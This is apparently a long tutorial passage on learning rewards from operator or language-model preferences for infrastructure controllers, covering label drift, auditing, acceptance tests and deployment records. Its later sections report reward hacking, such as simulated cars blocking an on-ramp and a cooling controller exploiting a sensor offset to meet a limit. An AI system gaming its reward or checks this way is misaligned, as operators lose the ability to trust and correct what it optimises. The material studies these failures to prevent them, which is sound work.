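where $V$ is the known part, such as minus the energy bill. A Gaussian process fitted to users' numerical scores provides the predicted satisfaction $\mu$ and its uncertainty $\sigma$. The number $\beta$ controls how readily the program tries uncertain settings.

Suppose the program treats it as certain that a 22 °C room is worth €3 a day to an occupant and a 20 °C room is worth €1.50. Heating the room takes 20 kWh a day at 22 °C and 14 kWh at 20 °C. At €0.20 per kWh, the values minus heating costs are −€1.00 and −€1.30, so the program chooses 22 °C. At €0.40 per kWh, they are −€5.00 and −€4.10, so it switches to 20 °C without requesting feedback from anyone.

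If an answer never comes, the program leaves its estimate of satisfaction unchanged. A late answer is still useful as long as the program links it to the right setting. But the method assumes that satisfaction is stable or changes slowly, and it needs scores in the same units as the costs.

Operators' comparisons may already reflect the tariff. The earlier answers about segments A, B and C gave an energy weight of about 0.17 per kilowatt-hour. If electricity cost €0.20 per kilowatt-hour at the time and operators cared only about its price, that weight equals 0.85 per euro. At a tariff of €0.30, the energy weight would rise to about 0.255 per kilowatt-hour, and B would lose its lead over A. If the engineer stores the tariff with each answer, the program can make this adjustment. Operators who also care about emissions would change their choices less, so the engineer should check the adjusted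 weight with a few new comparisons.

A change of staff is harder to interpret, because an operator's departure alone does not make their labels wrong. The engineer can give new operators 50 old comparisons, which takes 25 minutes. If everybody has the same preferences and slips 10% of the time, the new answers should match about 41 of the old ones. If only 30 match, the engineer should ask the longer-serving staff the same questions. If their answers have changed too, something about the network or its customers has probably changed. If only the newcomers differ, management has to decide whose priorities apply.

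#### Retiring old labels

When preferences drift gradually, the program can reduce the weight of each label as it ages:

$$\text{weight} = 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

The half-life $h$ is the time after which a label counts half as much. With 100 new labels a month, the weights eventually add up to about 917 full labels if the half-life is six months, but only 200 if it is one month. A shorter half-life lets the model adapt faster but makes it more sensitive to individual mistakes. The engineer can try several half-lives on past data and see which gives the best predictions of the following month's answers.

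The engineer should immediately remove some labels from training, however recent they are, such as choices that operators made on a screen that hid disconnected households. The engineer should archive these labels with the reason for their removal, in case somebody later asks why the controller changed.

Labels for unacceptable hours should keep their full weight until someone has checked that the failure can no longer happen or that the rule behind the judgement has changed. These labels are rare, and with a half-life of six months, a label for a serious failure two years ago would count for about 6% as much as a new one.

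## Using language models to label in place of operators

A language model can compare two segments in seconds, at any hour, once someone has described them in words. Operators then only have to write down their priorities and check a sample of the answers. Developers of chatbots already use such labels. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which text summaries from a model trained on AI feedback beat those from a conventionally trained model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback.

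A controller's log is a table of measurements, so the method needs more preparation there than it does for text.

### From measurements to a label

1. A program puts each segment's measurements into a template. For segment A it might produce: "Over this hour the town centre averaged 60 Mbit/s and the outskirts 10. The network used 8 kWh."
2. The engineer adds the operators' priorities, naming each objective and then the overall goal.
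3. The language model assesses each segment separately, on every objective and on the overall goal.
4. It compares the two segments and answers 1, 2 or, if it is unsure or finds no difference, 0.
5. The program discards the zeros and fits the reward model to the remaining answers, as it would to an operator's.

The template should also do any arithmetic. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports that several open language models were poor at comparing paths through a small grid world because they miscounted how often each path reached the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write a short program to do the counting, chose correctly on all 100 pairs tested.

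Some evidence supports discarding doubtful answers. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, language models voted on pairs of corrected sentences. Where people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77.4% of cases when the models were unanimous and 57.9% when they split two to one. The sample had only 50 pairs of each kind, so part of the gap could be chance. In infrastructure, a language model's answer may be doubtful because the objectives conflict, as they do between segments A and B. Discarding such answers would remove the labels that matter most for training the reward model.

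### One simulated junction

In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) used this procedure to train a traffic-signal controller. Their simulated junction had four approaches with two lanes each, and every five seconds the controller chose one of four green phases. The east-west lanes carried three times as much traffic as the north-south ones. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, supplied the labels. It received the density and queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that had just passed and the carbon they had emitted. Its instructions were to reduce the environmental impact while keeping throughput the same or only slightly lower.

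Every 5,000 steps, the program drew 5,120 random pairs and sent the language model the 1,024 on which three reward models disagreed most. It requested about 20,000 labels per training run, which would take an operator about 167 hours at 30 seconds each. The language model gave no clear preference for 44% of the pairs, leaving roughly 11,000 usable labels.

Zhao and colleagues put the cost at 10 to 20 US cents for one to two million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. That is only 50 to 100 tokens per comparison, but their sample description of a single segment has over 90 words, even with most of the lanes left out. The actual cost was probably higher, but even ten times as much would be at most $2.

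The controller trained with the language model's labels did better than controllers rewarded only for throughput or only for low emissions. It did not beat the baseline controller, whose reward was a hand-weighted sum of throughput and emissions. Throughput was similar, but traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with about 60 under the baseline.

To find that reward, the researchers tried nine weights and picked the best by watching the simulated traffic and checking its measurements. Nine training runs are little work for lower emissions at a junction that will operate for years. But the search grows quickly with more objectives. With four objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there would be 84 combinations, and labelling from a written goal would look more attractive.

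A second experiment, this time with equal traffic on all four approaches, tested whether the wording of the instruction could shift the balance between directions. With an instruction to balance the two directions, almost equal numbers got through in each. The north-south share rose to 58% with an instruction to prioritize that direction because of buses, and to 77% with one to ensure high north-south throughput in case of emergency vehicles.

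The wording clearly had an effect, but nobody could have predicted 58% from the word "prioritise". An operator who wanted 65% would have to reword the instruction, relabel the pairs and retrain the controller.

The 77% share would also not work as a permanent policy. About 1,400 vehicles an hour arrived in each direction. Even if all the north-south vehicles got through, only about 420 east-west vehicles could have, so the east-west queue would have grown by nearly 1,000 vehicles an hour. That may be acceptable for the minute an ambulance needs, but a high share of throughput does not guarantee the ambulance a green light.

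### Scoring a power grid

In Tu, Jiang and colleagues' *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (2026), a language model scored single steps instead of comparing segments. The controller set the power output and voltage of a simulated grid's generators once an hour to meet demand cheaply. Its ordinary reward already penalised overloaded lines, voltages outside the permitted range, and generators that changed output too fast or exceeded their limits on reactive power, which supports the voltage. The language model was supposed to add operating preferences that are hard to write as numbers.

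At regular intervals during training, DeepSeek-V3.2 received the state of the grid, the controller's action and the simulated result. The prompt told it to put safety first and use only the data supplied. It then had to work through a fixed list: whether the state was safe, which violation was the most serious, whether the action addressed it, what the recent trend was, which band of scores fitted, and finally the exact score. The full reward was

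$$r_t = \beta\, r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\, \Phi_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward, $\Phi_t$ is the latest score after any correction by an expert, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Between scorings the old score stayed in place, so some actions earned credit or blame for an earlier one. Since the score is not a difference in potential, it can also change which policy is best.

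The table shows averages on test days, with standard deviations in brackets. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The last column is the share of all line, bus and generator checks in which a limit was broken.

| Grid | Training | Operating cost | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | Ordinary reward | 577 | 7.41% (0.16) |
| 30-bus | With language model | 555 (15) | 4.26% (0.29) |
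| 30-bus | With language model and expert | 613 (12) | 2.53% (0.54) |
| 118-bus | Ordinary reward | 212,000 (105,000) | 9.61% (1.56) |
| 118-bus | With language model | 142,000 (57,000) | 9.33% (1.18) |
| 118-bus | With language model and expert | 178,000 (6,450) | 8.29% (1.15) |

On the small grid, the language model reduced both violations and cost. The expert's corrections reduced violations further, but the grid then cost 10% more to run than with the language model alone and 6% more than with the ordinary reward. On the large grid, the language model alone lowered the violation rate by 0.28 percentage points, much less than the spread. The improvement with the expert's corrections was clearer, but still only about as large as the spread.

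The controllers still broke limits in every case. The standard 30-bus grid has roughly 80 of these checks, so the best controller broke about two limits in an average hour. The 118-bus grid has about 400 checks, and the best controller there broke more than 30 limits in an average hour. Neither controller could run a real grid without a separate filter.

Tu and colleagues used one fixed random seed and tested each controller on ten simulated days. For the small grid, the number of days matters less than the seed, because the gaps between the violation rates are several times the spread across days. Training with a different seed might produce a better or worse controller from the same method, and they don't report how much such runs vary.

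The study also tested only limits that were already in the ordinary reward, so the drop in voltage breaches does not show that the controller learned the unwritten preferences the language model was meant to capture. A heavier penalty for breaches in the ordinary reward might have had the same effect, but the study did not test a controller trained that way.

### When an expert should step in

The program sent scores to an expert for review only when physical violations were severe or kept recurring, when scores stayed low, or when a score did not match the simulated outcome. It then collected the recent steps into a block. Given a second prompt, the language model wrote the expert a note on whether the scores looked reasonable and consistent and what to inspect first. The expert could change the current score or revise the rules for later ones.

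Suppose the voltage is far too low at five buses, but the language model gives a good score because the generators are moving in the right direction. The expert should lower the score, because the simulator calculates the voltages from the physics of the grid and its result shows whether a limit was broken. Tu and colleagues show a similar case, in which the language model underestimated how serious a violation was. Without corrections, violations on the small grid rose again several times late in training, which the researchers attribute to misjudged scores.

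A low score with no broken limit is harder to interpret. The language model may have misread the data, or it may be applying an unwritten preference, as the engineers intended. The expert needs to find out which before raising the score.

None of the triggers detects a wrong score on something the simulator does not measure. For example, a controller might satisfy every limit but switch a generator on and off in a way its operators dislike. If the language model approves of this, nothing looks inconsistent. The engineer should therefore add some randomly chosen steps to the expert's queue.

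### Asking for a scoring program instead

A language model can also write a program that does the scoring. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write ten such programs, each of which scored a whole segment of a robot's movement. The programs differed in what they measured and how they weighted it. Once written, they could label any number of pairs without further calls to the language model, and an engineer could read the code.

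In one version, an expert first compared 15 pairs, and the researchers dropped programs whose choices differed too much from the expert's. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the looser of their two thresholds requires agreement on at least 12 pairs. A program choosing at random would meet this threshold less than 2% of the time.

PrefCLM combines the scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that allows each program to leave some of its weight unassigned. Suppose two programs score segment A over B by 55 to 45, and a third scores B over A by 90 to 10. A majority vote would pick A, but PrefCLM's formula gives B 82% of the combined weight because the third program's scores are much further apart.

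On most of six simulated robot tasks, the resulting controllers performed about as well as those trained by a scripted teacher with an expert-tuned reward, and on two tasks they did better. Performance improved as the number of programs rose from one to three to ten, but 20 programs were hardly better than ten.

Ten people then tried a robot arm that fed them with a spoon. Three times during training, they said what they disliked, and the language model revised the scoring programs in response. Participants were more satisfied with the resulting arm than with the original or one trained on a single scoring program.

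The combination rule treats the programs as independent, which is doubtful when the same language model wrote them all. If a shared mistake makes all ten favour A by 55 to 45, the formula gives A a weight of 76%.

### Language models in wireless networks

Lu and colleagues call reward design a major bottleneck for learned control in Open RAN. Researchers in this field often have a language model set or write the reward rather than label segments. In *Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that judge outcomes from models that write reward code.

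Cai and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a language model used the number of devices in each part of an area to suggest positions for drones that relay their data. A reward for moving towards these positions raised the average data rate by up to 15%. In the second, a language model wrote the reward for a drone collecting data from sensors and added a term for staying near the middle of the sensors. This cut the drone's energy use by up to 6.8% in simulation.

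The second study rejected invalid reward code and then chose the candidate whose value changed most smoothly from one state to the next. Smooth rewards are easier to learn from, but smoothness does not show that a reward represents the right goal, since a reward of zero everywhere would be smooth and a controller could learn nothing from it.

*The LLM as a Network Operator* (2025) proposes turning an operator's instruction directly into reward weights. In one of its examples, an instruction to use less energy at off-peak times becomes a weight of −1 on energy and zero on throughput and delay. A controller that maximised this reward would switch the network off, if nothing else prevented it. If the labeller compared segments of the controller's behaviour instead, it would at least have to judge a segment without any service.

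Language models have also stood in for customers. *Reinforcement Learning With LLMs Interaction For Distributed Diffusion Model Services* (2023) gave language models different personalities and used their ratings of generated images as the reward for a controller that managed the image service. This avoids the cost of recruiting people, but the ratings are simulated and don't measure the views of the company's own customers.

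Cai and colleagues advise running language models offline or separately from the control loop, because the models are too slow for the fastest radio decisions. Labelling meets this condition, since the finished controller runs without the language model.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Language models usually label more consistently than people. In *TaP* (2025), a study of text, language models agreed with one another on over 90% of comparisons, while human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. If the company revises its priorities, a language model can also relabel 20,000 old pairs without taking up weeks of operators' time.

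A language model can give consistent rewards that are wrong. *RAGAM-AI* (2026), a study of resource management for computers at the edge of a network, asked a language model several times for the reward in each of 50 states. It concluded that the rewards were correct because they were stable, but a model that consistently rewarded poor service would also pass this test.

Suppose an operator mislabels 10% of comparisons at random, while a language model mislabels only 5%, but always pairs in which households at the edge of coverage lose their connection. The operator's random errors will average out, but the reward model will learn the language model's errors as part of the goal, and more labels will only increase its confidence in them.

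Labels can also be wrong because the written priorities are incomplete. In the traffic study, the instructions and descriptions covered vehicles and emissions but not pedestrians, so none of the 20,000 labels could reflect a preference for shorter pedestrian waits at the crossing, however well the language model followed its instructions.

Even when people remember every objective, they may describe the balance between them badly. The radio operator who preferred B to A and C to B might write, "Service on the outskirts comes first, then energy." A literal reader would choose B over C, because B gives the outskirts 25 Mbit/s and C only 12, but the operator chose C because it saved 4 kWh. A more capable language model might misread fewer descriptions, but it would still receive the same misleading sentence.

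### Auditing a sample against operators

To find such errors, operators need to judge some of the same pairs. At 30 seconds each, 200 pairs take 100 minutes. The engineer should choose them at random from all the pairs given to the language model, including those discarded because its label was uncertain. If operators have a clear preference on many of the discarded pairs, then discarding them removed information that the reward model could have learned from.

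When operators check a language model's labels, they should not know the model's answers. In a small audit of text judgements, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) hid which system had produced each output and randomised which one appeared on the left. Ten volunteers judged 20 examples, and on average 87% of them agreed with the language model. The audit included only examples where the model had scored the two outputs differently, so it did not test the model's ties.

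A language model's agreement rate with operators is hard to interpret without knowing how often operators agree with each other. Two operators who have the same preferences but each independently mislabel 10% of pairs will agree on only 82% of them, so a language model that agrees with them on 80% is about as reliable as another operator. At least two operators should therefore label each pair, so that their agreement rate can be measured.

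Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversations with people who have dementia, three raters judged each of 400 pairs. A language model matched the majority on 81.3%, with a kappa of 0.64. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement.

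With 200 pairs and 80% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Engineers who want to check the result after each human label and stop once it is precise enough need a method designed for that. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests one on comparisons of chatbot answers, where a language model agreed with people about 62% of the time. The method needed about 1,970 human labels to produce a range seven percentage points wide. An ordinary 95% interval of that width would need about 740 if the sample size were fixed in advance.

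A high overall agreement rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the language model agrees with operators on 176 of 180 ordinary pairs but on only 8 of 20 in which households lose service. Its overall agreement is 92%, but it is wrong on 12 of the 20 pairs where mistakes do the most harm. The engineer should audit about 50 more pairs from each situation that matters, such as outages, emergencies and large differences between areas, and report the agreement rate for each situation separately.

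If the language model's disagreements with operators follow a pattern, the engineer should first look for a missing measurement in the template or a missing priority in the instructions. Once the engineer has corrected the problem, the program can relabel all the pairs. If the model still disagrees with operators on one kind of question, operators should answer those questions themselves.

The audit has to be repeated when the language model, the template or the priorities change, and when the controller starts producing situations that were not in the last sample. Each audit needs new pairs, because instructions adjusted to fit the old pairs will score too well on them.

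## Testing the controller and watching it in service

A reward model can match operators' answers on every audited pair and still train a bad controller, because the audit uses existing segments, while training searches for behaviour that scores higher than anything in them.

In the invented radio network, more cells might be awake on the outskirts on evenings when service there is good. Suppose the labelled segments had between four and eight cells awake, and speed rose by about 3 Mbit/s with each extra cell. These segments don't show whether operators cared about speed or cells, so the reward model may end up rewarding cells. It will still predict operators' choices almost perfectly, but a controller trained on this reward can wake twelve cells and run each at such low power that speed drops.

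| Stage of training | Cells awake | Speed on the outskirts (Mbit/s) | Predicted reward | Operators preferring it to the existing controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 5 | 12 | 5 | |
| Early | 7 | 18 | 7 | 64% |
| Middle | 8 | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| Late | 10 | 16 | 10 | 58% |
| Final | 12 | 9 | 12 | 31% |

The predicted reward keeps rising, while operators' approval rises and then falls. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in language models and notes that the position of the peak depends partly on the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data.

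### Accurate reward models, failed controllers

Rewarding cells instead of speed is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good results in its data. Tien, He and colleagues studied this on simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). A script labelled 52,326 pairs per task, and the reward models predicted the script's labels on new pairs from the same kind of recordings.

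| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failed controllers than for the successful ones, so poor training of the controllers does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot kept moving the spoon towards the back of the head.

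Removing irrelevant measurements greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the model needed the misleading measurement, which was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In the scratching task, the remedy was to add a measurement of whether the robot had scratched successfully. A radio engineer could similarly give the reward model the number of households below 10 Mbit/s, instead of relying on it to infer this from raw signal data.

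### When people supply the labels

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found the same problem with human labels. At every step, each of their controllers takes a plan from a trusted policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, and creates 256 random variations of it. A reward model scores the variations, and the controller carries out the first action of their weighted average. The harder the controller searches, the more weight it puts on the highest-scoring plans.

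One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer. When the researcher preferred one clip, that preference matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted 97% of the held-out labels. The trusted policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but with hard search on the learned reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. The drawer opened in six of ten runs when a script put all 300 pairs in the true order, but never opened when the script used only the pairs the researcher had decided. Variations of a good plan differ only slightly, so the planner needs close pairs to be in the right order. Engineers may therefore gain more from showing operators extra measurements for close pairs than from collecting more answers about easy pairs.

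Search sometimes did harm, but on a window-opening task, where a script supplied the labels, it improved results regardless of the number of labels. All the tasks were simulated, and only two people supplied the new human labels.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much damage a given amount of search can do. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$, where 1 means the same weight as under equal weighting. The distance moved from equal weighting is

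$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - 1)^2}$$

If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ across the plans, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\, s$$

For example, let the predicted scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let $\sigma_e$ be 0.5. The top plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but choosing it alone makes $s$ about 16, so the true result could be 5.2 points worse than no search. Spreading the weight over the best 64 plans lowers the predicted gain to 1.27 and $s$ to 1.73, so the true gain is at least 0.4.

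### Signs in the logs

A reward model's accuracy on old segments poorly predicts whether it will score the planner's plans correctly. In the drawer task, a reward model trained on 500 scripted labels judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true values.

A rising predicted reward is not a reliable sign either. It rose as true performance fell in that version of the drawer task, but with human labels both fell together. Engineers should run several checks each week:

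- Operators compare new segments from the controller with segments from the old one under similar demand. A drop in approval is the most direct warning.
- A classifier tries to distinguish current measurements from those in the labelled segments. If it is right about half the time, the two look alike. If it is right 95% of the time, the reward model is scoring situations that nobody has judged.
- The program records how much several reward models disagree. High disagreement should trigger a review, but low disagreement does not prove that the reward is right. Bakshi and Bose found that it understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes.
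- Somebody looks at the ten highest-scoring hours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inspecting such extreme cases when training language models.

The company should also count each known type of failure separately. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards calculated from images of robots, describes cases where the success rate rises while one type of failure becomes more common.

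### Remedies

The first fix to try is labelling the current controller's behaviour. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's behaviour, the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. A penalty for disagreement between reward models raised it to 975, above the trusted policy's 898. But new labels do not always work. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest controller's behaviour in 50 rounds, and the controller still performed poorly.

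Comparing the current controller with a trusted one each time may help. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used such comparisons to correct written rewards. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed had learned to block a motorway on-ramp, because merging vehicles would have slowed the traffic.

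Their program learns a correction to the written reward and keeps it close to zero wherever that reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the correction mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one. Across four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including the correction method of Cao and colleagues. A script supplied the preference labels. Training for longer on the corrected reward did no harm in the traffic task but eventually made an insulin controller worse.

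Another remedy limits how far the controller may move from a trusted policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The controller maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. The distance measure can itself contain errors that a controller exploits. Tien and colleagues penalised departures from the labelled recordings, using a classifier to estimate the distance, and performance got worse.

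Bakshi and Bose instead set the strength of the search by testing the reward model on 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. If the model ranks them no better than chance, the planner does not search. When a script supplied the rankings for this test, the robot succeeded in every run on two tasks and kept 86 to 94% of the trusted policy's return. When the rankings came from the researcher whose labels had trained the reward model, the planner relied too heavily on the model, and the drawer opened in five of ten runs, compared with all ten when the other researcher ranked the pairs. The people who test a reward model should therefore not be the ones who trained it.

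### An acceptance test

The engineer should set the pass marks before the test and take new segments from the finished controller.

Operators first judge 200 pairs. If the reward model predicts 80% of their answers, the 95% margin of error is the same 5.5 percentage points as in the audit of a language model's labels:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

With 200 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs. If 100 of the 200 pairs compare the new controller with the existing one and operators prefer the new one in 60, the plausible range is about 50% to 70%, barely enough to conclude it is better.

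The next part counts breaches. If $p$ is the chance of a breach on any day, the chance of 300 independent days without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so 300 days without a breach give 95% confidence that the daily rate is below about 1%. Breaches could still occur, and a rate just under 1% would mean three or four a year.

A controller that breaches a limit on one day in 200 has a 22% chance of passing. If the engineer makes ineffective changes after each failure and tests again, the chance of passing within three attempts is 53%. All attempts therefore belong in the report. Three hundred simulations of the same ten recorded days do not count as 300 independent days. Simulated days also measure the breach rate only in the simulator. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 days without a breach, so for the power cap, a tested action filter is much stronger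 evidence.

The report should give every objective, the worst-off users and every limit their own line. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Existing controller | New controller | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, centre (Mbit/s) | 55 | 48 | At least 40 |
| Average speed, outskirts (Mbit/s) | 12 | 22 | At least 20 |
| Slowest 5% of households (Mbit/s) | 3 | 2 | At least 3 |
| Energy per hour (kWh) | 6 | 7 | At most 8 |
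| Hours over the power cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hours over the exposure limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 5.1 | 7.8 | None |

This controller fails because of the slowest households, even though its learned reward rose by 50%. That reward has no pass mark because the controller was trained to raise it.

### From the simulator to the equipment

Simulation should include conditions absent from the controller's training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one traffic-signal controller on a single pattern of journeys. It handled similar patterns but performed worse under very different ones. A controller trained on varied patterns still outperformed signals that adjust their green times to detected vehicles, even when the journeys were unlike any in training. The junction was hypothetical,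 and the simulated drivers used the software's default settings.

The new controller can then run beside the existing one without acting. It receives live measurements and records what it would do, which exposes missing data, wrong units and proposed actions that would break a limit. Operators can review the moments when the two controllers differ most. However, this stage cannot show how the new controller would perform over a whole evening, because the existing one may already have used power that the new one would have saved for the football crowd.

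Next, the controller runs in a small area or for limited periods, with a fallback. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a fallback, tested in a simulated office. The system discarded plans whose first action had too uncertain an effect and switched to a default controller when no safe action was left. In the radio network, the fallback needs the running total of power used in the hour. Without it, a fallback that takes over at minute 40 could exceed the cap even if its settings are normally lawful.

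The switch and the fallback stay in place during full service. The company can run the old controller on a few randomly chosen days each month to check whether the new one is still better. Retraining produces a new controller that needs its own acceptance test, even when the company retrains because preferences have changed.

### What changed in the cooling trials

The live cooling experiments that saved 9% and 13% of energy are a well-documented example of the stage of limited control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how DeepMind and Google ran them with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

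Before releasing a new model, the team tested how well it predicted the effect of changing one setting, such as the number of chillers. They compared the predicted change in energy use with what experts and past data suggested. In early models, the settings had no effect on the predictions. This had not shown up in their ordinary prediction error because the old controller rarely varied many of the settings. The average error across these tests became the main criterion for releasing a model.

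The learned controller and the existing one then alternated daily. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Control returned to the existing controller when no safe action was left or when the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. The researchers and Trane could also switch the learned controller off at any time, but only Trane could switch it back on.

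The people running the buildings mainly changed the limits, not the reward. They could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Several needed revision:

- Some limits conflicted, so at times no action was permitted. Luo and colleagues found the conflicting rules and worked with Trane to fix them.
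- The existing program sometimes took actions that the rules denied to the learned controller, which would have chosen them too. The team relaxed those rules.
- Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

Operators need to examine a controller's successes as well as its failures. In one case, the supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F, but a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor used to check the limit. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for miscalibration, which assumes that the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was reading low instead, the water was above the limit.

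These trials did not use preference learning. Luo and colleagues name better use of direct human feedback as future work.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor might ask why the radio network cut speeds in the town centre at 19:10 on 3 March. To trace that decision back to its feedback, the company needs linked records:

1. The action log gives the measurements, the proposed action, any change by the filter, what the equipment did and the controller's version number.
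2. The version record identifies the reward model, objective weights, limits, code, simulator and random seed used in training.
3. The reward model's record lists every label used and its weight, and every label removed, with the reason.
4. Each label record links to the two segments and shows what was on the screen, the answer, the date and the operator's role. If a language model answered, the record names its version and includes its instructions.
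5. The approval record contains all the acceptance tests, any exceptions and the name of the person who authorised release.

If the log shows that the filter lowered the power to stay under the cap, no operator's preference explains the cut. Otherwise, the auditor can use the reward model to score the actual hour and an alternative without the cut. If the actual hour scores higher, the auditor then looks for labels that might be responsible, such as 40 comparisons from football evenings.

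To check whether particular labels influenced a controller's decision, the engineer has to refit the reward model without them, because a neural network does not record which labels produced a score. If the action the controller rejected now scores higher than the one it chose, the labels probably influenced the decision. Chance can also change a close ranking, so the engineer should repeat the fit with several random seeds, both with and without the labels. Retraining the controller on the new rewards then shows whether its behaviour changes too. Refitting requires the original measurements, so the company should keep every labelled segment for at least as long as any controller trained on it is in service.
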